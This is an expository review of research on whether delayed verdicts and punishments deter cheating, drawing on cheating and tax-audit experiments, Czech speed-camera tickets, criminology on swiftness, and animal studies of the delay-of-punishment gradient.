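A numerical example shows how dread of punishment could make a player more honest when the wait is longer. Cheating earned a player about 5.8 units more than an honest guess, before any punishment, and the expected punishment was about 3.5 units. Suppose that the round just before a punishment causes half as much distress as the punishment itself, the round before that a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. The expected loss from cheating then rises to 5.3 units with one round to wait, so the player still cheats, but to 6.7 with three rounds, which makes honesty the better choice.

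Players in the experiment did the opposite when they learned the verdict immediately. The table shows how often players cheated under each arrangement and what the two theories predict. Round 1 is the round in which the cheating happened. The dread column gives the prediction for when both dread and anxiety are strong.

| What was late | Punishment in | Cheating | Discounting predicts | Dread predicts |
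|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Round 2 | 38.2% | Least cheating | Most cheating |
| Punishment only | Round 4 | 53.2% | In between | Second most |
| Resolution only | Round 4 | 50.4% | In between | Third most |
| Both | Round 6 | 37.5% | Most cheating | Least cheating |

Players cheated most when the punishment came in round 4 and less when it came earlier or later. This pattern fits neither discounting, which would make cheating rise steadily as the punishment moves later, nor strong dread, which would make it fall. When the punishment came in round 4, learning the verdict early or late made little difference to how much players cheated.

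Discounting and dread together do not explain these results. Moving the punishment two rounds later increased cheating by 15 points when players learned the verdict immediately, but reduced it by about 13 points when they learned it late. In both cases, a caught player waits equally long between the verdict and the punishment. If discounting outweighs dread during that wait, the later punishment should increase cheating in both cases, and if dread is stronger, it should reduce cheating in both.

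Buckenmaier and colleagues know of only one theory that fits their results, proposed by Baucells and Bellezza in 2017. It says that people adjust to a coming event while they wait for it, which affects how they feel about it afterwards. As a result, a loss can hurt least after an intermediate wait. The card game was not designed to test this theory, so the fit is only a reason to test it on new data.

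The result could also be partly luck. The groups had between 66 and 85 members, and the clearest differences, between late punishment alone and the two arrangements with the least cheating, had p-values of 0.03 and 0.02. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for comparing four groups in pairs. The evidence for the reversal as a whole is stronger. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a reversal this large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. But neither discounting nor dread predicted it, so a replication would be more useful than another explanation.

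The version that the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* accepted in 2021 gives the same four cheating rates as the 2020 working paper. It adds separate analyses of men and women, and the differences between arrangements are statistically significant only for women. The estimated effects for men are at least as large but much less precise, so this does not mean that timing affects only women. Compared with late punishment alone, the arrangement with no delay cut the odds of cheating by an estimated 55% among women and 61% among men, and the arrangement with both delays cut them by 51% and 65%.

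These results are hard to reconcile with the tax experiments. In Trento the verdict came late and any fine followed immediately, which corresponds to late resolution alone in the card game. In the card game, that arrangement produced more cheating than no delay (50.4% against 38.2%), although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). In Vienna the payment date was the same for everyone and only the verdict date varied. The closest comparison in the card game is between the two arrangements with punishment in round 4, where the difference was under three points, compared with nineteen in Vienna.

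The length of the wait may explain some of this. Players who waited two rounds of a card game had little time to worry, and they had guesses to make in the meantime. The games also differed in how much players could learn about the risk before they decided again.

### Fear, or never seeing how rare audits are

Kogler and colleagues favour an explanation based on how people learn about a risk, rather than on dread. Psychologists have found that people who read that an event has a small chance of happening, such as 15%, tend to act as if it were more likely than that. People who learn the same risk from experience tend to act as if it were less likely, because most of the time they see nothing happen.

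In the Vienna experiment, the audits came in rounds 3, 12 and 21. Students with immediate feedback therefore went through two stretches of eight rounds without an audit. Students without feedback knew only the 15% audit probability stated in the instructions. On this account, the delay kept people honest because it prevented them from learning how rarely audits happened.

Two findings support this. The gap between the groups grew with the number of rounds, as we would expect if experience causes it. The students who had to wait also agreed more strongly that the chance of detection was high (4.2 on the nine-point scale, against 3.2) and that severe fines had kept them honest (5.3 against 4.1), although both groups had read the same figures. But the experimenters asked only at the end, after the waiting group had learned about its audits. By then, a student who had paid honestly may have exaggerated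 the risk to justify having paid.

Overestimating the risk of an audit cannot be the whole reason the waiting students paid. A caught evader lost twice what he had evaded, so a student who cared only about the average outcome would pay only if the chance of an audit seemed to exceed 50%. Few students can have mistaken a 15% chance for one that high. Dislike of risk or a sense of duty must have been a large part of why students in both groups paid, with the perceived chance of an audit changing some decisions.

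The learning explanation also partly accounts for the card game results. Under every arrangement, players who cheated learned the verdict before their next opportunity to cheat, so all players had the same chance to learn from experience. Without a difference in that chance, late resolution no longer made people more honest. Learning does not explain why the date of the punishment mattered.

It cannot account for the Trento result. Those students each made a single decision, before any audit had taken place, and read the same description of the risk. If the difference is real, something about the three-week wait caused it, and dread is a plausible explanation. Fear might affect honesty over a three-week wait but not over a half-hour one. But so far, the evidence that fear of a late audit makes people honest comes mainly from those 52 students.

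Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, provide more direct evidence that audits change the risk people perceive. They asked participants in a tax game how likely an audit was and gave them an incentive to answer accurately. Participants thought an audit was less likely just after they had been through one, even though the experimenters told them the true chance every round. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, named after the belief that a shell never lands in the same place twice.

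So people can misjudge a risk even when they are given the correct number. In this case, however, an audit triggered the misjudgment, whereas the explanation for the Vienna result depends on long stretches without an audit. When Kogler and colleagues excluded the rounds just after each audit, the gap between their groups shrank only from about 19 points to 16.

Kasper and Rablen also show that the effect of an audit depends on how the agency chooses whom to audit. When the audits targeted the participants who reported least, people became more honest after an audit. They could infer from being selected that they had reported less than most others and could reduce their risk by reporting more. Real tax agencies mostly select returns that look suspicious, so evaders might learn that evasion makes an audit more likely if the agency reports its verdicts quickly. The Vienna students could not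 learn this because their audits came in the same rounds whatever they paid.

Researchers at the Vienna University of Economics and Business have planned an experiment that could help separate the effects of fear and learning. Their paper, *Timing is Everything*, describes an online tax game with 300 participants and 24 rounds. As before, some participants would receive feedback after every round and others only at the end. A new group would receive it halfway through and at the end.

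If silence works by keeping the described risk vivid, people in the new group should become less honest once they learn at the halfway point how few audits there were. If it works through dread, honesty should weaken as the halfway verdict approaches, because there is less waiting left to fear, and recover when a new wait begins. Fines could make the two explanations harder to tell apart, since people who have just lost money sometimes cheat to win it back. In the card game, players whom the experimenters had punished were more likely to cheat at the next opportunity.

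WU Vienna's project page lists the experiment as not yet begun, and no results appear to be public. A further variation would show the waiting participants someone else's audits after each round, so they could see how rare audits are while still not knowing their own verdicts. If they stayed honest, dread would be the better explanation.

The distinction matters for anyone who wants to use late checks deliberately. If people are honest because they overestimate the risk, the effect should wear off once verdicts start to arrive. Even with a three-year delay, a tax agency sends out verdicts every year on older returns, so a taxpayer with a long filing history has had many chances to learn the actual risk. An effect caused by dread could last, because a person who knows the risk exactly can still dislike waiting.

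### Who would be deterred by dread

People's stated preferences about punishment are consistent with dread. In the scenario study *Dreading delayed punishment*, Jaynes and Wilson found that people strongly prefer immediate sanctions. They point out that the traditional view implies the opposite: if swift punishment deters better because it is worse to receive, people should want to be punished later. Negative emotions during the wait would explain why they don't.

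This is weaker evidence about honesty than it seems. Someone who would rather pay a fine today than next year dislikes waiting, but perhaps not enough to give up the gain from lying. People may also want to get a sanction over with for practical reasons, such as planning the following year. All three experiments also used fines, for which the preference was weaker.

Dread prevents a false report only if the reporter anticipates it before filing. Unexpected worry after filing makes the evader miserable but comes too late to prevent the lie. It might still make the next return more honest, because the worry begins soon after the lie even if the fine is years away. Some people will also correct a return they are worried about, if the agency allows it.

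The reporter also has to know that the report is false. A taxpayer who hides income can escape the worry by declaring it, but an honest forecaster who might wrongly fail the check cannot. Suppose that worry is proportional to the chance of failing and that a third of honest reports fail. An honest reporter then worries a third as much as a liar who is certain to fail, so honesty removes only two-thirds of the liar's worry. The remaining third may push people towards vague forecasts that nobody can check, or towards making no forecast at all.

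Dread also requires the reporter to keep the possible check in mind. The Trento students had reminders, since they had a date in their diaries and had left their student record books with the experimenters as a deposit. Someone who forgets about a tax return within a month will feel very little dread, and the prospect of worrying will not deter someone who expects to forget. In an organisation, the employee who writes a report may also move to another job before it is checked, leaving a colleague to wait for the result.

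These effects may not apply to AI systems. For the simple learning agent described earlier, the time between a report and its verdict does not change the total reward unless the designers add a penalty for it. A language model often does nothing more in a conversation after it answers, so it may have no wait to anticipate. It could still answer more cautiously after reading that an audit is coming, because the human writing it learned from describes people doing so. That caution would show that the model responds to the mention of an audit, but not that a longer wait has any effect.

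## Swiftness, certainty and severity in the study of punishment

The idea that punishment should come quickly is much older than the experiments on late audits. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria made the best-known argument for it in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764). He held that prompt punishment is more just because it spares the accused the torment of uncertainty. He also held that it is more useful, because people associate a crime more strongly with its punishment when the interval between them is short, and so come to see the crime as the cause and the punishment as its unavoidable effect.

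These two reasons can conflict, because the dread of waiting for a punishment can itself deter. The argument about association doesn't depend on discounting, because it concerns what people learn from a punishment. It could therefore hold for someone who cares about next year as much as today.

For *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) invited 1,900 economists and criminologists who had published on crime to take a survey. Of the 255 who answered, 48% thought that swiftness played a major role in deterrence, and another 24% thought it played at least a minor one. But of those who answered a question about the evidence, 35% knew of none and 22% called it scarce. Because most of the invited scholars didn't respond, the answers may not represent the whole field.

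Governments have acted on the same belief. The US Congress passed the Speedy Trial Act of 1974 partly to control crime, and British governments led by both main parties have promised faster justice. *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, by Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, quotes the statement in a 2012 British policy paper that justice "needs to be swift if it is to be effective".

### Why swiftness is hard to isolate

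Faster punishment is usually also more certain, because a slow system loses evidence and cases. If crime falls after a court speeds up, the cause could therefore be the higher chance of punishment rather than its speed.

The running example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose some cases now collapse after the check. An agency that takes two years to impose the sanction loses 40% of its cases, while one that takes six months loses 10%. For a reporter with an annual discount factor of 0.95, the discounted expected sanction is 0.81 at the slow agency and 1.32 at the fast one. The gain from lying is 1, so reporters lie to the slow agency and tell the truth to the fast one.

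Nearly all the difference between the agencies comes from the cases that the slow one loses, rather than from its delay. If it cut its delay to six months and still lost 40% of its cases, the expected sanction would weigh only 0.88, and people would still gain by lying. If it kept the two-year delay and lost only 10%, the figure would be 1.22, enough to make people honest.

Timothy Kundro and colleagues found that people punish more harshly after a delay. When judges or managers choose the penalty, this could hide a benefit of swiftness, because slower punishments would also be heavier. Fixed fines avoid this problem.

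### Programmes that changed several things at once

The most prominent attempt to use swift punishment is Hawaii Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), which promised probationers certain and immediate punishment for violations such as failing a urine test. Many readers took an encouraging 2009 evaluation by Hawken and Kleiman as evidence that swiftness works. But Dušek and Traxler point out that HOPE changed the severity, certainty and swiftness of punishment together, and that later trials of similar programmes failed to reproduce its results.

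Those failures are as hard to interpret as the original success, because the trials changed swiftness, certainty and severity all at once. Swiftness may make little difference, or probationers elsewhere may already have faced a high chance of detection, which left less for a new programme to improve.

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety Program has the same problem. It began in 2005 with people rearrested for drunk driving. To be released on bond, they had to give up alcohol and take a breath test at the county jail twice a day. Anyone who failed faced a quick but modest sanction.

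Two tests a day make detection much more likely. Suppose they raise the chance of being caught after drinking from 1% to 90%. Ignoring timing, the expected sanction becomes ninety times as large. Imposing the sanction after one day instead of six months increases its present value by only about a fifth, even for an impatient person with an annual discount factor of 0.70. So even if a programme like this greatly reduced drinking, that would not show whether the speed of the sanction contributed.

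Licence suspension looks like a cleaner comparison. Many American states let officials suspend a driver's licence soon after a failed breath test, without waiting for a conviction. Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina compared these laws with laws that impose suspension only after conviction, and found that immediate suspension reduced alcohol-related fatal crashes while the later suspension had no clear effect.

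But a driver who loses a licence at once cannot keep it by bargaining for a lesser charge, so the immediate penalty is also more certain. It also takes some drinkers off the road during the months before trial, which would prevent crashes even if the law deterred nobody.

### Scenarios and court records

Researchers can avoid these confounds by describing a penalty in a written scenario instead of imposing one, and changing only its date. In 2001, Nagin and Greg Pogarsky surveyed 252 students at the University of Arizona about drinking and driving. The certainty and severity of the penalty predicted whether the students said they would offend, but its swiftness did not. According to Abramovaite and colleagues, other studies of drink-driving have found that swiftness has some influence, in some cases a more consistent one than severity has.

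Dread could explain a weak result. If the students preferred immediate sanctions, as the respondents in *Dreading delayed punishment* did, an earlier penalty would have counted more because they discounted it less, but also counted less because they had less time to dread it. The two effects could have roughly cancelled out.

A survey may also miss present bias. Someone outside a bar late at night weighs an immediate ride home against a later penalty. A student answering a hypothetical question will receive neither, so the bias would not show in the answers. Real offenders could therefore care more about swiftness than survey answers suggest.

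Laboratory studies have not settled whether swiftness contributes to deterrence. Abramovaite and colleagues describe a 1988 review, mostly of laboratory experiments, in which it did, but not once the analysis included intervening variables. The later card game that separated verdicts from punishments also gave no simple answer.

Studies of actual offenders have also had mixed results. A 1994 study of 13,801 convicted drunk drivers in New York found no effect of swiftness on reoffending. A 2015 study in Dallas found that people arrested quickly reoffended less, though this difference shrank after 30 days. People the police find quickly may differ from those who take months to find, for instance in having a fixed address and a job.

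Other researchers compare whole regions. Pellegrina (2008) found more crime in Italian regions with slower courts, but the crime could be slowing the courts by giving them more cases. Dušek (2015) studied a Czech reform that shortened criminal procedure and found only weak effects on burglary and embezzlement.

Abramovaite and colleagues tried to separate the three parts of deterrence with data from 41 police areas in England and Wales between 1994 and 2008. They measured certainty by the share of crimes the police detected, severity by the average prison sentence, and swiftness by the average number of days from the offence to the end of court proceedings. For theft, that average was 104 days. They tested whether changes in these measures in one year predicted crime in the next, after adjusting for permanent differences between areas and for national trends.

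A 1% longer wait was associated with 0.07% more theft the following year. Burglary and violence showed no clear relationship with the wait. On this estimate, doubling the wait for theft cases from 104 to 208 days would be associated with about 5% more theft, and doubling the detection rate with about 14% less. A second method, which allowed for the possibility that rising crime makes detection harder, gave an estimate of 0.05% for waiting times.

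Ordinary discounting could produce an effect of this size only if thieves were very impatient. If they react equally to a 1% fall in the chance of detection and a 1% fall in the weight of the punishment, the estimates imply an annual discount factor of between 0.33 and 0.55, well below the 0.74 that Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated for Italian offenders.

Something other than impatience may explain part of the relationship. A faster court can imprison a persistent thief sooner, which prevents thefts without deterring anyone. Crime could also affect the wait, since a lasting rise in theft would lengthen this year's queue and continue into next year. The method treats waiting times as independent of crime because much of the delay comes from court administration and absent witnesses. This is reasonable for individual trials but less convincing for an area where courts have too many cases.

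Such confounds may explain why a Danish study found the opposite of what Beccaria would predict. Andersen (2020) used a change that shortened the time between charge and imprisonment for young offenders. Those whose cases moved faster reoffended more. But as Dušek and Traxler explain, the change also affected the offenders' ages and when they were in prison. Someone imprisoned at 17 comes out younger than someone imprisoned at 18, and young people commit more crime, so the result does not mean that prompt punishment made these offenders more likely to reoffend.

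### Speeding tickets near Prague

Dušek and Traxler's own study avoids most of these difficulties. It uses five speed cameras in Říčany, a commuter town just outside Prague. Each camera measures a car's average speed over several hundred metres and records every car, including those that obey the limit. Between 2014 and 2018, the cameras recorded 26 million trips and the town issued about 56,000 tickets.

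A driver who exceeds the limit by 14 to 23 km/h receives a fine of 900 Czech crowns, about $40. The fine does not rise for repeat offenders, and the town does not inform insurers. A late ticket therefore carries the same penalty as a prompt one, and it doesn't take the driver off the road. The owner has 15 days after delivery to pay, after which the total can reach 5,000 crowns.

The first set of data covers about 14,250 tickets from a period of administrative delays. In autumn 2014 the cameras were already recording offences, but the national police approved the cameras one at a time, and the town had to hold each camera's tickets until that camera was approved. A busy fifth camera then produced more cases than the office could handle, and by mid-2015 the typical ticket went out about 90 days after the offence.

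For the second set, Dušek and Traxler persuaded the town to run an experiment. From October 2015, the office's software put each day's offences in random order. One clerk worked from the top of the list and sent roughly a third of the tickets within four days, while the rest usually went out two to four weeks after the offence. The experiment added 11,250 tickets, and chance largely determined which of them were sent quickly.

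Drivers slowed down immediately after a ticket arrived. Before the ticket, about a quarter of their trips were above the speed limit. That share fell by 44% in the backlog period and 34% in the randomized period, and the effect lasted for the 24 weeks of the follow-up. The delay made no consistent difference. The table gives the results for the backlog period, adjusted for factors such as the camera and the month of the offence.

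| Time from offence to sending | Tickets | Fines paid on time | Fall in share of trips above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 days | 843 | 73.3% | 12.1 points |
| 5 days to 4 weeks | 3,829 | 72.2% | 10.8 points |
| 4 to 8 weeks | 3,117 | 66.9% | 10.9 points |
| 8 to 12 weeks | 2,295 | 65.6% | 11.0 points |
| 12 to 16 weeks | 4,167 | 65.4% | 11.3 points |

Even allowing for statistical uncertainty, a delay of one to four months reduced a ticket's effect by no more than about a fifth. The surveyed scholars had expected a reduction of about a third. They had also expected very prompt tickets to work much better than tickets sent after a week or two.

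The backlog data offer slight evidence of such an advantage, but few tickets went out that quickly, and the evidence is weaker under other methods. In the randomized period, when prompt tickets were common, they reduced speeding no more than tickets sent within two weeks.

The main analysis may be flawed because it covers only cars that passed a camera both before and after the ticket arrived. After a long delay, more cars had stopped using these roads, and their drivers may have been different. Dušek and Traxler repeated the analysis with a method that kept most of these cars and found much the same result.

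Delay did reduce on-time payment, by 7 to 9% (about five to seven percentage points) among backlog tickets sent four or more weeks after the offence. Most of the scholars had predicted this reasonably well. Very prompt tickets may have helped a little. In the randomized period, owners whose tickets went out within a day were about four percentage points more likely to pay on time, but the result falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

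The evidence on payment is weaker than the evidence on speeding, because the fall in payment appears in the backlog period, when delays were not random. The randomized period showed no clear fall in on-time payment, but only 333 of its tickets were more than four weeks late, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about seven.

Payment over longer periods follows no simple pattern either. After a year, the backlog groups had mostly caught up, probably because the town pursues people who do not pay. But in the randomized period, owners of the 333 late tickets were six percentage points less likely to have paid within a year.

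### What a late ticket tells the driver

A late ticket makes drivers less likely to pay but no more likely to speed. Dušek and Traxler think this is because drivers learn something different about each decision.

A driver deciding whether to pay on time needs to know whether the town pursues people who don't. Suppose the fine is 900 crowns, and he expects to owe 5,000 if he ignores it and the town pursues him. If he cares only about the average cost, he should pay on time when he thinks the chance of pursuit is above 18%. A ticket that arrives after three months suggests a less organized office than one that arrives within days. If the delay lowers his estimate from 20% to 15%, he will ignore the fine, even if he does not discount the future.

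Payment may have fallen for other reasons. The town has only a year from the offence to collect the fine, so a late ticket leaves less time for enforcement. That should make payment fall gradually as the delay grows, but payment dropped once the delay passed three to four weeks and then stayed about the same. Drivers may also doubt a ticket for a trip they barely remember, or feel annoyed that the town took so long. Dušek and Traxler mention both possibilities, but their data do not clearly separate them from the possibility that drivers take delay as a sign of weak enforcement.

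For speeding, what matters most to a driver is whether the cameras lead to fines, and any ticket answers that. Its date says something only about how soon the next fine would come. In Dušek and Traxler's model, the next ticket arrives either one period or two periods after the offence. Let *c* be the expected fine and *q* the chance that the driver gives to the earlier date. With *β* for present bias and *δ* now the discount factor for a single period, the fine weighs

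*βδc* × [*q* + *δ*(1 − *q*)]

when the driver decides how fast to go.

A prompt ticket may raise *q*, but this changes only the part in brackets, which always lies between *δ* and 1. If the two dates are 100 days apart and the annual discount factor is 0.74, *δ* is about 0.92. A driver certain that the next ticket will come at the later date gives the fine only 8% less weight than one certain of the earlier date. Present bias makes no difference to this comparison, because both dates are in the future. But learning that the cameras work can raise *c* several-fold for a driver who had assumed that nobody checked them.

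*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020), an earlier study of the same cameras, supports this account. It compared drivers just above and just below the speed that triggers a ticket, a threshold the town had never announced. Drivers near this threshold are otherwise very similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the ticket. Getting a ticket reduced the share of trips above the limit from 30% to 20% and the chance of another ticket by 70%. Ticketed drivers showed no sign of returning to their old habits two years later.

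The same study found that a more severe fine had little additional effect on average, even though the fine rises from about $40 to $85 above a second speed threshold. Drivers also did not learn exactly how much speeding the town tolerates. Most of those who changed their behaviour slowed to just below the official limit. They seem to have learned only that the town enforces the limit, and a larger or later fine would still be consistent with that.

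This helps explain why news about enforcement had the opposite effect in the Vienna tax experiment, where students knew the chance of an audit from the start. The Czech drivers did not know their chance of being caught, and they learned from the ticket that somebody was checking. Whether a verdict makes people more honest may depend more on what they already believed than on when it arrives.

### An earlier result that disappeared

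The project's first conclusion about speeding was the opposite. In a December 2015 draft, *Experience with Punishment and Specific Deterrence*, Dušek and Traxler reported that a ticket reduced speeding more than twice as much if it arrived within a month. They marked the draft as not for citation, and it used only the first 15 months of data, which was too early for the randomized tickets to contribute.

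Much of the difference may come from how the draft measured speeding before the ticket. It compared all of a driver's trips in the four weeks before the ticket arrived with those in the twelve weeks after. When a ticket came quickly, those four weeks included the offence itself. If a driver made ten trips in that time and sped on two ordinary trips and on the one that led to the ticket, her rate before the ticket would be 30%, compared with 22% if the offence were left out. When a ticket came late, the offence fell outside the four weeks. Prompt tickets would therefore seem to reduce speeding more even if every driver reacted in the same way. The 2024 paper leaves out the trip that led to the ticket.

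In the abstract of the version titled *Swiftness of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler report clear effects on payment but only limited evidence of an effect on speeding. Their 2024 study seems to exist only as a working paper. Dušek gave the same two main findings in the abstract for his lecture *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (2026), scheduled for June in Hamburg. The change since 2015 comes from better data, which is a reason to trust the current result more, but it also shows how easily a study of delay can produce a false effect.

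### Learning from a penalty and expecting one

A late ticket starts working later than a prompt one, even if it works just as well once it arrives. Based on the estimates from the backlog period, a commuter who passes the cameras ten times a week will make about 14 more trips above the limit if her ticket takes 13 weeks to arrive than if it arrives at once. The harm from delay grows with the number of decisions a person makes while waiting.

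The study measures what people do after they receive a ticket. It does not show whether they would speed more if they knew beforehand that tickets took three months. The delays came from paperwork that drivers could not see, so a driver without a previous ticket had no reason to expect any particular delay. Those who received a late ticket may have come to expect the next one to be late too, though nobody asked them, and they still slowed down as much as the others.

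Testing anticipation would require telling people about the delay. One town could announce that tickets will arrive within three days, and a similar town could announce that they will take three months. Researchers could then compare speeds before the first tickets go out. The towns would also have to convince drivers that the chance of a ticket was the same in both, because people might otherwise take the longer delay as a sign of weak enforcement.

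Even that experiment would provide little evidence about waits of several years. At an annual discount factor of 0.74, a three-month delay reduces the present value of a fine by only about 7%, while a three-year delay reduces it by about 59%, so drivers could ignore the shorter delay and still respond strongly to the longer one.

Each Czech ticket stated the day, time and place of the offence, so a driver could connect the fine to the trip even after three months, without the short interval that Beccaria thought necessary. Late verdicts often lack this detail. For example, a forecaster who learns only that her accuracy was poor over the past five years has to work out for herself which forecasts went wrong and why.

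## Linking an act to a late consequence in animals and people

An animal punished late has the same difficulty as that forecaster, because nobody can tell it which act the punishment was for. The later a punishment or reward follows an act, the less it changes how often the animal repeats it. Psychologists call this the delay gradient and have mostly measured it over seconds rather than months. *Increasing the suppressive effect of delayed punishers* (Meindl and Casey, 2012) reviews laboratory and applied research on punishment and describes ways to make late punishment more effective.

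### How fast the effect fades

In *The Delay-of-Punishment Gradient* (1959), the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats to run to another compartment to avoid a shock, then shocked them for running. The later the shock came after they ran, the longer the rats persisted in running. Solomon, Turner and Lessac (1968) found a similar pattern in dogs. They hit puppies with a rolled-up newspaper for eating meat, either as soon as the puppies began to eat or 5 or 15 seconds later. When they later left the dogs alone with the meat, those hit immediately resisted it longest.

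Cohen (1968), in *Punishment*, measured how much stronger a late shock has to be to work as well as an immediate one. An immediate shock of about 0.2 milliamperes was enough to make rats press a lever much less often. When the shock came 7, 14 or 28 seconds after the press, about 0.5 milliamperes was needed, two and a half times as much. The strength required was roughly the same at all three delays, so most of the loss of effect seems to happen within the first seven seconds.

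*Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior* (2024) also found that a delay of six seconds was enough to weaken a punishment. Rats worked for sweet food while the shocks that came with it grew stronger, and the researchers recorded when the rats gave up. A three-second delay made no significant difference. The rats made about 22 responses before stopping when the shock was immediate, about 48 when it was delayed by six seconds, and about 51 when it was delayed by twelve. With the twelve-second delay, they accepted shocks about eight times as strong as they did with no delay.

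In people too, a delayed penalty suppresses a response less than an immediate one. Banks and Vogel-Sprott (1965) found this with electric shocks, and Trenholme and Baron (1975) found it by taking away rewards that people had earned.

Steady discounting cannot explain a gradient this steep in people. Someone with an annual discount factor of 0.74, the estimate for Italian offenders, would discount a penalty by less than one part in a million over 28 seconds. Rats may be far more impatient than people, so the explanation for rats needs a separate test.

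### Which act gets the blame

One reason for the gradient is that an animal keeps acting until the consequence arrives. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* (2005) describes a task in which a hungry rat has two levers, one that always produces a food pellet and one that does nothing. The rat can easily tell which lever produced the food if the food comes at once. But if the food comes late, the rat may have pressed both levers in the meantime, and may have pressed the useless one last.

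Suppose a rat does something new every four seconds and receives a shock 24 seconds after pressing a lever. Five other acts come between the press and the shock. If the rat blames all six equally, the press gets only a sixth of the blame, and the rest discourages grooming, sniffing or whatever else it was doing. Repetition helps the rat single out the press, because the press comes before every shock while the other acts vary. But anything the rat does constantly will also come before every shock.

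People also find it harder to connect an act to a late consequence. The Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour analysts, describes a 1986 experiment in which students could win or lose money. Longer delays weakened both the students' responses and their belief that their actions had caused the result.

A forecaster can easily put most of the blame for a poor result on the wrong acts. Suppose she makes 20 forecasts a month, guesses at two of them to save work, and learns only that her monthly score was poor. If she blames all 20 equally, 90% of the blame falls on the 18 she did honestly. A larger penalty increases the blame on every forecast by the same proportion, so it may make her more reluctant to forecast without making her more honest.

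### Illness hours after a meal

Rats can learn to avoid a food that made them ill even if the illness began hours after they ate it. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) lists learning across delays of minutes or hours among the findings that theories based on close timing cannot explain.

John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed in 1966 that animals are also more inclined to link a consequence to some kinds of cause than to others. Their rats drank flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill and gave others an electric shock. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while the rats that had been shocked did the opposite.

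A rat seems predisposed to connect illness with something it ate, which excludes nearly everything else it did before getting sick. If it ate only one unfamiliar food that day, only one likely cause is left hours later. Taste aversions do get weaker with longer delays, so time still matters. But they suggest that much of the usual decline in learning with delay comes from the other possible causes that build up in the meantime.

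The same predisposition can lead people to blame the wrong food. In 1978, Ilene Bernstein reported giving children an unusually flavoured ice cream before chemotherapy that causes nausea. They were later less likely than other children to choose that ice cream, even though the drug, not the ice cream, had made them sick.

Expectations about causes affect what reporters learn too. A taxpayer who receives a letter from the tax agency will think of her tax return first. A forecaster whose prediction fails could blame her method, her data or bad luck. If she always blames bad luck, she will learn nothing from the verdict, however soon it comes.

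### Signals, reminders and stated reasons

If a late punishment is weaker because the animal partly links it to other acts, then marking the punished act should restore the effect even when the punishment stays late. Fleishman, Tedford and Perkins (1970), in *The effect of delay of punishment on choice behavior*, tested this with 24 rats that could press either of two bars for food, which always came 30 seconds later. Over 120 choices, the experimenters shocked the rats for pressing whichever bar they preferred. Rats shocked after 24 seconds moved away from that bar significantly less than rats shocked immediately. But when a signal came after the press and before the late shock, the rats moved away about as much as they did with an immediate shock.

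On this measure, the signal restored nearly all of the lost effect. Discounting of the shock cannot explain the difference, because the shock came after 24 seconds with or without the signal. However, the signal may itself have become a punishment. Once a rat learns that the signal precedes a shock, the signal frightens it, so pressing the bar has an unpleasant result well before the shock arrives.

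A fourth group of rats had experienced the signal and the shock together 40 times before the test. If fear of the signal kept rats away from the bar, this training should have given the group an advantage, but it did no better than the group without the training. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the untrained rats had many trials in which to learn to fear the signal, and with about six rats in each group, the experiment could detect only a large difference.

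A tax agency could send a similar signal by telling filers within days that it has selected a return for audit, even if the audit takes two years. Filers would then know which return would be audited while they still remembered preparing it.

When nobody can give a signal at the time of an act, a reminder can accompany the later punishment. The Behaviorist Book Club describes a study of two children who kept hitting themselves or other people. Staff could not intervene immediately, so after each episode they made the child act out the whole sequence again. The hitting soon fell almost to zero. This is limited evidence that the reminder caused the drop, because the study had only two children and the summary doesn't compare late punishment with and without the re-enactment. The hitting may have fallen because the children found it unpleasant to repeat the sequence.

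Giving a reason for a rule can also make the timing of punishment matter less. In a 1969 experiment, Ross Parke used a loud noise to punish boys for touching forbidden toys. Some heard it as they reached for a toy and others only after they had picked it up. The early noise worked better when the boys had heard no reason, but timing mattered much less when an adult had explained that the toys were fragile.

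A rule stated in advance can also work for rewards. Behaviorist Book Club's *Delayed outcomes and rule-governed behavior among "noncompliant" and "compliant" boys* summarises a 1996 experiment in which an adult told preschool boys what reward they would get, and they kept working for it even though it came 15 to 20 minutes later. The rule let the boys anticipate the reward, so they did not have to work out afterwards what it was for.

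*Disciplining young children*, a review of studies on verbal instructions and reasoning, concludes that explanations usually do not change young children's problem behaviour. This is compatible with Parke's result, because an explanation can help a child understand a penalty even if it cannot replace the penalty.

*When punishment strikes late* reports a laboratory game in which players could punish one another, but each punishment took effect five rounds after it was imposed. The late punishment still increased cooperation considerably, but it was efficient (worth what it cost) only when it was clearly linked to the punished player's past contributions. Cooperation rose even without that link, perhaps because players knew that others could punish them. But a player who receives an unexplained penalty has little idea what to do differently.

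### From seconds to months

Laboratory gradients may have little to do with the delays in a legal system. In *Celerity and Deterrence*, Pratt and Turanovic (2018) question the practical relevance of the early psychological studies. Dušek and Traxler, describing this objection, note that those studies typically measured delay in seconds.

The objection is right that Cohen's results for 28 seconds cannot predict the effect of a penalty that comes 28 days later, and that no court can impose a sentence within seven seconds. But if punishment worked only when it came that quickly, the Czech speeding tickets, each of which named the offence, would not have slowed drivers down after three months.

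But the same mechanism can operate over months when nobody names the act. Suppose a consultant exaggerates her findings in one report, and two years later the client leaves without giving a reason. By then she has written 50 more reports, raised her prices and hired new staff. She has the same problem as the rat with two levers, although her delay is more than two million times the 24 seconds in Fleishman's experiment. The client could solve most of it by telling her which report was at fault.

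Even then, she may not remember why she exaggerated. She would learn from the letter that the report was wrong, but she might need her old notes to see whether she had been careless, short of time or trying to please the client. Someone who must wait years for a verdict therefore benefits from recording her reasons along with the report.

This reply to Pratt and Turanovic is an inference from short experiments. A better test would give people equally late and equally severe verdicts but tell only half of them which act the verdict was about. If the reply is right, naming the act should have a larger effect on people who have done many similar things since.

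### Delay compared with the time between consequences

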